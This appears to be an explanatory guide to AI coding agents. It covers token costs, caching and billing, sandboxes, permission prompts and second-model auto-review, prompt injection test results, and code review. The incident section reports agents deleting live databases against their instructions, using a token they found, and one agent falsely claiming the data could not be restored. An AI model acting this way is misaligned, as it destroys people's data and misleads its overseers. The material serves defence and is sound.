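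The cost grows faster than the number of calls. A run of 100 calls would send 16,850,000 tokens, 3.6 times as many as a run of 50. Splitting the 50 calls into two conversations of 25 would send 2,800,000 tokens, 40% fewer, provided the agent didn't have to reread in the second what it had found in the first. Starting a new conversation for an unrelated task therefore saves money. Compaction also makes later calls cheaper.

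A chat conversation grows in the same way, but it starts smaller and has fewer calls. In the missing cent example, suppose the chat starts at 3,000 tokens and takes four exchanges that add 1,000 tokens each. A chosen-file tool sends `money.py`, the repository map and its instructions once, about 4,000 tokens in all. The agent starts at 20,000 tokens and needs nine calls, eight that request a tool and one that reports the result, each adding 1,000 tokens.

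| Way of working | Model calls | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistance | 4 | 18,000 | 9 cents | 4 cents |
| Chosen-file tool | 1 | 4,000 | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Coding agent | 9 | 216,000 | $1.08 | 23 cents |

If the developer's time costs $100 an hour, 20 cents buys about seven seconds of it. The agent has the highest token cost of the three, but saving a few seconds of copying and pasting makes up for it.

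### What prompt caching saves

With prompt caching, the provider stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. If N is the number of new tokens, R the number of repeated ones, p the price and r the fraction of the price charged for a repeat, then

cost = p × (N + rR)

At $5 per million tokens, and a tenth of that for repeated tokens, the 50-call run costs 0.167 × $5 + 4.508 × $0.50, or about $3.10. That is 87% less than it would cost without caching.

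Bolin explains that with caching, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The bill still grows faster than the conversation's length, because the provider charges for the cached tokens again on every call. In the example, repeated tokens still make up almost three quarters of the $3.10.

A cache only helps if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. In Codex, several things can break the match:

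- changing the tools the model may use, since their definitions come near the start of the prompt
- switching to another model
- changing the sandbox settings, the approval settings or the current folder

Codex once lost cached text because it listed some outside tools in a different order between calls. Where possible, it now leaves the earlier text unchanged and adds a message at the end, for example when the approval settings change. OpenAI lets developers use the same method to change GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort without losing the cache.

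Caches also expire. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, text stays in the standard cache for five minutes, and storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. The five-minute fee would raise the cost of the example from $3.10 to about $3.30.

A single cache miss late in a long run noticeably raises the cost. By call 40, the prompt in the example has 137,000 tokens, and the call costs about 8 cents with the cache and 69 cents without it. A developer who asks a short follow-up question after lunch may pay for the whole conversation again at full price.

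*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching on agents that answered research questions by searching the web. Each agent had 10,000 tokens of instructions, and the researchers ran 40 sessions per model with each caching method. For the runs without caching, they put a unique code at the start of each prompt so that no two prompts began alike. A harness that puts the current time there unintentionally prevents caching in the same way.

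| Model | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78–79% |
| GPT-4o | 46–48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–41% |

The ranges cover three methods: caching everything, caching only the instructions, and leaving out tool results. The savings are smaller than the 87% in the worked example partly because real bills include output tokens, which caching doesn't make cheaper. Providers also gave different discounts.

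Caching the instructions alone worked about as well as caching everything, because the instructions made up so much of each prompt. That probably isn't true of long coding runs. In the 50-call example, caching only the starting 20,000 tokens would save 19%, because most of the repeated text is code and command output the agent has collected during the run.

### The example at current prices

The $5 price and 50-cent cache price match those for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. Newer models have different prices, and some have much larger discounts for cached text. The table applies Anthropic's current prices and the short-prompt prices from OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which predates GPT-6.2, to the same 50 calls:

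| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Run without caching | Run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $23.38 | $3.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $18.70 | $1.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $37.40 | $2.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $46.75 | $6.18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $9.35 | $0.78 |

For agents, the cache price can matter more than the headline price. New input costs 60% more with Fable 5.2 than with Opus 5, yet the cached run costs less with Fable 5.2. The table assumes that every model needs 50 calls and the same number of tokens, which is unlikely.

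### How much a coding task really uses

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands agent. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-turn chat about code. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely and found that reading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even at its reduced price.

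The same task can cost very different amounts from one run to the next. When a task was run four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the largest differences were thirtyfold. Four runs are too few to show the full range.

Spending more did little to improve accuracy, which rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models generally used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, probably because they kept trying instead of giving up. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

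A developer can't easily predict the bill. Human ratings of difficulty were a weak guide, since 6.7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts weren't much better. Their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39 (1 would be perfect), and every model's forecasts tended to be too low.

A fuller task description lowers the average cost of a task but doesn't make the cost more predictable. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, while the variation between runs stayed the same. This variation also makes small savings hard to detect. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times on a cleaner and a messier version of the same code, and warns that a difference of about 10% on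 a single task may be noise. A team that tries a new setting on two or three tasks will learn very little about how much it saves.

The most expensive runs are no more likely to succeed than cheaper ones, so a spending limit per run seems more useful than a cost forecast. Stopping an agent once it has spent several times the usual amount would probably lose few good results.

### From flat subscriptions to metered billing

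A flat monthly fee works when customers use similar, limited amounts. Agents made usage much heavier and more uneven, and the companies behind the three best-known products all changed their terms within about a year.

- **June 2025, Cursor:** The $20 Pro plan had included 500 fast requests a month. Cursor replaced them with $20 worth of model use at the vendors' token prices. Many users hadn't understood the change, and on July 4 the company apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges. It explained that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones.
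- **June 2025, GitHub Copilot:** GitHub began enforcing a monthly allowance of "premium requests", 300 on the Pro plan, and charged 4 cents for each extra one. More expensive models used up several requests at a time.
- **August 2025, Claude Code:** Anthropic added weekly limits to its Pro and Max subscriptions, on top of limits that reset every five hours. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and said that some people had been running Claude Code around the clock.
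- **June 2026, GitHub Copilot:** GitHub replaced premium requests with AI Credits, which it deducts according to the tokens a customer uses.

Charging by the request stopped working because a single prompt could lead to dozens of tool calls. GitHub counted each prompt a developer sent as a Copilot premium request, but didn't count the tool calls that followed. A quick question and a 50-call agent run could therefore each count as one 4-cent request, even though the agent run might use $3 of tokens at list prices.

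GitHub announced the switch to credits on April 27 (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). It had already paused new sign-ups for some individual plans because usage had grown so quickly, Neowin's *It's official* reported. Under the new system, every plan includes a monthly allotment of credits, and GitHub charges for input, output and cached tokens at each model's listed price (GitHub, 2026). Customers on paid plans can buy more credits. Before the change, GitHub offered individual subscribers a report that estimated their new costs, according to its *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing*.

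Companies that buy Claude Enterprise pay for usage as well as for each seat. In its guide for their administrators, Anthropic warns that Claude Code uses tokens much faster than ordinary chat, and recommends spending caps.

Metering is fairer to people who mostly ask short questions, since they no longer help pay for other people's agent runs. But it moves the risk of an unusually expensive run from the vendor to the customer, who can't predict the cost and has to pay even if the run fails.

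### What companies spend

When most users ran Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day and about $50 to $60 a month. The newer version gives $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month across Anthropic's business customers, with 90% of users below $30 a day. The average has at least doubled as people have moved to more expensive models and probably also given agents more to do.

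Thirteen dollars buys about four of the cached 50-call runs on Opus 5. For a developer who costs a company $15,000 a month, even $250 in tokens adds less than 2%, so a small productivity gain would cover it. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests with terminal agents, which would more than cover the tokens if those pull requests were worth as much as the earlier ones.

Averages are a poor basis for a budget, however, because a minority of users account for most of the tokens. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, and an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many as one at the 10th.

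Token spending had little to do with how much code engineers produced. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Engineers also use agents for research, planning and data analysis, which may never lead to a commit, so the extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted. But a company that raises its token budget shouldn't expect a matching rise in code. New models can also strain a budget, because in weeks when engineers used a newly released one, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

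Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to press reports cited by Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues. Its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet". Uber evidently couldn't tell from its own figures whether the tools were a good investment.

Press reports can exaggerate the cost of heavy use by ignoring caching. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a *Fortune* article about Meta, where employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and the top user averaged 281 billion. *Fortune* estimated that the top user's tokens cost over $1.4 million by applying the full price of $5 per million to every token. With caching, the worked example averages 66 cents per million, and at that rate the same tokens would cost about $186,000.

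### Cost per merged change

To compare ways of working, a team needs the full cost of a change that it actually keeps:

cost per merged change = (tokens for all runs + hourly cost × people's hours) ÷ merged changes

The top line includes failed runs and the time people spent on them. Suppose the web shop's developers give an agent 100 tasks at $3.10 each. They discard 30 results and submit the other 70 as pull requests, of which reviewers merge 60. People's time costs $100 an hour.

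| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 runs at $3.10 | $310 |
| Writing the tasks | 100 × 6 minutes | $1,000 |
| Checking results before discarding them | 30 × 10 minutes | $500 |
| Reviewing pull requests | 70 × 30 minutes | $3,500 |
| Total | | $5,310 |

Each merged change costs $5,310 ÷ 60 = $88.50. Tokens account for $5.17 of that, which is more than the price of one run because the cost of the 40 failed runs is spread over the 60 merged changes. The real token share would be a little higher, since failed runs tend to use more tokens.

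With these numbers, halving token use would save about $2.60 per merged change, while cutting review time from 30 minutes to 15 would save $29. A model that costs twice as much per run but gets 70 changes merged, with the same amount of human work, would lower the cost to about $80 per merged change. For everyday changes, the cheapest model therefore often costs more overall, especially if its code takes longer to review.

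On very large jobs, tokens can cost more than people's time. GitHub's Copilot rewrite used $120,000 in tokens, about ten times the cost of the lead engineer's three weeks at $100 an hour, though teammates' reviews added more human time. When one person supervises dozens of agents, tokens can easily become the largest expense, so caching and the choice of model matter much more.

Some vendors of analytics software leave out people's time and divide token costs by merged pull requests, which Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues show can be misleading. In a week when an engineer makes twice as many commits as usual, they use only about 20% more tokens, so the cost per commit falls by 40% and the engineer looks more efficient, whether or not the agent contributed. Useful research that doesn't end in a commit also counts as waste, and handwritten code counts as if the agent had produced it for free.

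Some of the work of handling an agent's output falls on people who never used the agent. In a survey at JetBrains, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. At $100 an hour, that time costs $160, compared with $65 for five days of Claude Code at Anthropic's average. Respondents estimated the hours themselves, and some of the material would have needed attention whoever wrote it. A team can get a better figure by recording, for a few weeks, how long people spend on each agent-written change, including changes the team rejects.

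## How is an agent kept from doing damage?

A bad pull request does no harm until someone merges it, but a bad command can delete a database while the agent is still working. As tools took over more of the work, people began checking it later, and more could go wrong before they looked:

| Way of working | What a person checks first | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistance | Each pasted snippet | Private code has left the developer's machine |
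| Chosen-file tool | Each diff | The tool has changed files, but hasn't run the new code |
| Agent with manual approval | Each command | The agent has read files, and earlier commands have taken effect |
| Agent without manual approval | The finished pull request | Commands have deleted files, sent data out or changed a live system |

The last row differs from the others because a pull request lists only changes to the project's files. A reviewer could read every line and still not learn that the agent had also emptied a database.

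Most of what agents do is harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 calls would include about four irreversible ones. Sending a customer an email counts as irreversible, so the share for ordinary coding may be lower.

### Permission prompts and command lists

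With a permission prompt, the harness shows the developer a command and waits for approval before running it. Until August 2026, Claude Code worked this way by default for most edits and commands.

A permission prompt helps only if the developer can tell what the command will do, which isn't always obvious. In the web shop, `pytest` runs the project's code, including whatever the agent has just written, so it is less safe than it looks.

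Command lists reduce the number of approval prompts by allowing some commands automatically and forbidding others. OpenAI (2026) says that in its own setup, Codex may look up pull requests on GitHub without asking, while some dangerous commands need approval or are blocked. Administrators can also set limits that employees can't override.

These lists usually match the first words of a command, not its effect, so a rule that allows `python` allows any Python program, including one that deletes files. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had written this rule. A rule that forbids a command can be too narrow, because another program can often do the same thing. It still prevents many accidents, such as Bun's agents discarding each other's work with Git.

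### Approval fatigue

Developers who see dozens of prompts a day may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless, and users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented.

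Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring a person's approval as well would still have let 110 through.

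The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and developers protecting their own database may well be more careful. Anthropic was also looking for evidence about whether to drop its prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers got through the most prompts. Even so, a safeguard that missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands in a test is a poor one to rely on alone.

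Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. In Anthropic's June 2026 figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule to allow some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. In the February data from Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.)

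Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. About 32% of them supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only when a run goes wrong slowly enough for the user to notice, which rules out commands that finish in seconds.

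### How Codex limits its commands

A sandbox limits what a command can do whether or not anyone reads it. In Codex, the operating system enforces these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* separates them from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask to go beyond them. The main sandbox modes are:

- **Read-only:** Codex can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- **Workspace-write:** Codex can edit files and run ordinary commands in the project folder. This is the usual default for local work.
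- **Full access:** Codex has no sandbox limits on files or the network.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, workspace-write also turns off network access for commands by default. In the web shop, Codex could therefore edit `money.py` and run the tests without asking. It would need approval to download a missing library or change a file outside the project.

Programs that Codex starts have the same limits. Allowing Python inside the sandbox doesn't give a Python script written by the agent access to the internet. This solves much of the problem with command lists, but a rule that lets `python` run outside the sandbox brings the problem back.

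Codex also makes the project's Git history read-only inside the sandbox, which helps protect earlier versions. But the agent can still delete or overwrite files it has permission to edit, and Git can't restore uncommitted work.

Limits on an agent's file and network access work best together. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out private files, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then gain network access.

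Sandboxing also makes approval fatigue less likely. It reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of its post on the feature. The remaining prompts would mostly be for actions that go beyond the agreed limits.

### Tools outside the sandbox

Bolin states that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Agents often also use tools from MCP servers, programs that connect them to services such as databases and issue trackers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin says these tools "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails".

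Suppose the web shop connects Codex to a database tool that can delete orders. The tool runs separately from Codex's commands, so it may still be able to delete orders when those commands have no network access. OpenAI says Codex always asks for approval if a tool labels an action as destructive, but this depends on the action being labeled correctly. It is safer to give the tool a database account that can't delete anything.

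Anthropic describes options for isolating Claude Code that range from a sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier and can cover more of the system, including the tools that run inside it. But the agent can still use a password it has for a live database elsewhere, unless the virtual machine's network rules block the connection.

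Codex's cloud version has access to the network and to passwords and other secrets while it installs the project's libraries, but it removes the secrets before the agent starts. The agent then works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access.

### Approval by a second model

Vendors have started using a second model to review actions that the developer would otherwise have to stop and approve. In Codex, this feature is called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it changes who reviews a request to leave the sandbox but does not change the sandbox's limits.

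Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions in OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The second model approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The second model can make mistakes too. In OpenAI's tests, it rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, such as by deleting data or weakening security. It also doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

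In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, but riskier actions go to a second model for a quick yes or no. If the second model decides to block an action, it examines the action again more carefully. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

Anthropic reports that, in its tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

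Though few, these cases are a better guide to accidents than the test with 1,053 paid testers. The command in that test was clearly dangerous, while a real mistake can look like a sensible step towards what the user wanted.

On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, it had found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. People chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

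### When agents deleted live data

The best-documented case from 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the service when it ran into a login problem. On its own initiative, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, this erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

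The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported.

The agent could delete the volume because it had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available, though the company hadn't made the choice clear. Crane says Railway didn't offer them.

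A token limited to the test version would have prevented the deletion. A sandbox without network access would at least have forced the agent to ask before contacting Railway. Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written instructions not to run destructive commands, but these didn't prevent the deletion. When asked later, the agent listed the rules it had broken, but its answer isn't reliable evidence of why it acted as it did.

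Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. With that delay, the service would still have gone down, but PocketOS could have recovered much faster.

A similar accident had drawn wide attention in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an app on Replit, an online coding platform, when its agent deleted the app's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it. The agent had permission to change live data. A separate development database, which Replit introduced after the incident, would have protected the live data from the mistake.

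A year later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups recovered only part of the data. Again, a login that worked only for the test database would have prevented the loss.

Agents can also destroy files on a developer's machine. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to mishandled junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. A sandbox that checks the actual location of files can protect those outside the project, but the project's own files still need a backup.

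### Separate credentials and restore points

The database cases are a strong reason to use separate credentials (the passwords and tokens that give access to a system). The web shop could give its agent a login for a test database of made-up orders and keep the live login on another machine. The agent then couldn't delete real orders even if it mistook one database for the other.

An agent without access to the live system can't investigate a fault that appears only there. A read-only account can help, but it may still expose customers' names and addresses.

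Claude Code's web version keeps the real GitHub credential outside the agent's sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential instead, and a separate service checks each request before adding the real one. For example, the service can make sure that the agent sends changes only to the branch it is working on.

Software makers can also remove dangerous commands from their tools. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that version 8 of Prisma, a database tool, has no command to reset a database. This prevents one kind of accident, but an agent with full access could still delete the data another way.

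A restore point is a saved state that a developer can go back to, such as a Git commit made before the agent starts. OpenAI recommends starting with no uncommitted changes and committing often, so people can undo an agent's work in small steps. Some tools also save files automatically before each edit.

Databases need their own backups, stored where the agent's credentials can't delete them. PocketOS had backups of its live data, but deleting the volume made them unavailable too. A team should also practise restoring a backup, so that it finds out before an emergency if the backup is incomplete or months old.

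### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

An agent reads project files, web pages, tool results and other text, some of which may contain instructions from an attacker. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The model receives this text in the same prompt as the user's request, so it can mistake the attacker's instructions for part of its task.

Copy and paste is less risky than using an agent, because a plain chat window can't open other files or run commands. Pasted text can still contain hostile instructions that lead to a harmful answer, but the developer has a chance to notice the problem before using the answer. An agent may act on the instructions immediately.

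Claude Code checks what its tools return and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. By default, Codex searches stored copies of web pages, which reduces its exposure to hostile live pages, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences in July 2026, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each:

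| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The same Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without permission checks, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode helps them. Attacks on Codex succeeded much less often when Auto-review was on. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the vendors' browser tools. Newer versions may give different results.

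Zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, because there were only 72 scenarios and the ten attempts at each weren't independent. In a separate test with artificial attacks, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, helped Anthropic reduce auto mode's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

Limits on files, networks and credentials still help when an attack gets past the model. An agent can't reveal a password it can't read, and without network access its commands can't send private code to an attacker. Allowing only certain websites is weaker than blocking network access, because data can sometimes leave through a permitted connection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures of this kind led Anthropic to revise its designs. An agent that has to read unfamiliar web pages or code should therefore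 have no access to valuable secrets, even if its network connections are restricted.

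## Who reviews and understands code that an agent wrote?

Most teams still want a person to read each change before it goes into the shared code. Agents have sped up writing code far more than reviewing it, so reviews pile up. The developer who submits a change may understand it little better than the reviewer, because neither wrote it.

### Why faster writing leads to a backlog

Suppose the web shop's team produces 20 changes a week and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each one, which takes 10 hours in total. If agents double the output to 40 changes and each review takes just as long, the team needs 20 hours a week for reviewing.

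If it has only 15, ten changes a week go unreviewed. After eight weeks, 80 are waiting, and the team would need more than two and a half weeks to clear them even if nobody wrote anything new. A faster agent would only lengthen the queue. To merge more, the team has to spend more time on review, make each review quicker or skip some reviews.

Developers are also submitting more changes, and the changes are getting bigger. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that over the past year at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the amount of code in each change that a person merged rose by 106%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code for review (1.51 × 2.06). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting for review.

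Houck also cites research in which developers wanted, ideally, to spend about 7% of their time on review. For a team of five working 40 hours each, that is 14 hours a week, less than the web shop needs after its output doubles.

Houck writes for DX, which sells productivity research to engineering organisations, but independent work supports the same conclusion. Chen and Stratton, for example, found that reviews took longer when firms used agents. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that their November update draws on 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers, so the problem isn't limited to one unusual company.

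### Do more changes mean more breakage?

DORA, a research programme at Google, studies how quickly and reliably teams deliver software. Its *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Teams that used AI more tended to deliver more software, but their delivery was less stable, meaning roughly that more changes broke something or needed rework. A year earlier, AI use had been linked to both slower and less stable delivery, according to TechTarget (2025).

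Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weaknesses in the steps after code is written. Without good automated tests and quick feedback, a team that makes more changes lets more faults through. Teams with tightly coupled systems, where a change in one part easily affects another, saw little or no benefit from AI.

This account is plausible, but the survey shows only a correlation and relies on people's reports about their own teams. Chen and Stratton instead used work records supplied by the company Jellyfish, which says an earlier version of their paper found faster coding and no apparent loss of quality. The two results may differ because the researchers measured different things at different firms.

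Newer figures suggest that some of the breakage was temporary. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. In more than 22 million runs from August 2026, the success rate for teams' main shared version of their code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. Yet most teams weren't delivering faster. Activity on unmerged work had risen by 40% since the first quarter, which is consistent with a growing review queue. CircleCI sells testing services, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, though the counts come from actual runs rather than opinions.

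### How carefully people review

A team can shorten the review queue by reading less carefully, and some reviewers seem to do so without deciding to. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study that followed reviewers over time. As reviewers saw more pull requests from agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. This pattern resembles the approval fatigue developers show when prompted to approve commands, but the agents may also have improved, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

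Felder and colleagues also cite evidence that reviewing an agent's code can take more back-and-forth than reviewing a person's. One likely reason is that a human author can explain a choice that looks odd. If an agent made the choice, the developer who submitted the change may have to ask the agent, and its explanation can be wrong.

Having agents review each other's code can also shorten the queue. In the Bun rewrite, reviewing agents caught a serious memory error, but 19 known regressions got past them and the tests. A reviewer that sees only the diff, as Bun's did, would probably miss that the web shop's bad patch leaves invoices wrong.

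An agent with access to the whole repository could check the invoice code too, especially if its instructions say that invoices must match the checkout total. This would save people some reading, but they would learn less about the code. When the next complaint arrives, someone on the team will still need to know how the shop rounds its prices.

### Do developers understand an agent's code?

When Chen and colleagues had 20 students use both Copilot and an agent, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. On a five-point scale, where 1 strongly favoured Copilot and 5 strongly favoured the agent, the average was 2.45. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). If students had no real preference, a result at least this lopsided would turn up about 7% of the time.

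The students' comments support this result. One student said the agent's changes "seemed kind of hidden". Another asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. A third hadn't expected ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. With Copilot, by contrast, one student found that the bad code and errors helped them understand the changes.

These are students' impressions of their own understanding, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. The students were also new to agents. Someone who has used one for a year may know better what to ask for and when to stop it.

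Agents also let people do work they couldn't have done before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work previously beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills. But developers are less able to spot a plausible mistake in an unfamiliar area, so those doing new kinds of work probably need a knowledgeable reviewer more than those doing familiar work faster.

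### An experiment on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and had little to gain from an unfavourable result.

They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment went like this:

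1. Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI.
2. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio. A random half could use a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, could see their code and could write the full solution if asked.
3. Everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. It had 14 questions worth 27 points, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation, and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

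The largest difference was on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. They took only about two minutes longer on average than the group with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, though four of them ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

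Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
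| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. So people could use AI and still learn. Those who asked only about concepts were also no slower than the AI group's average.

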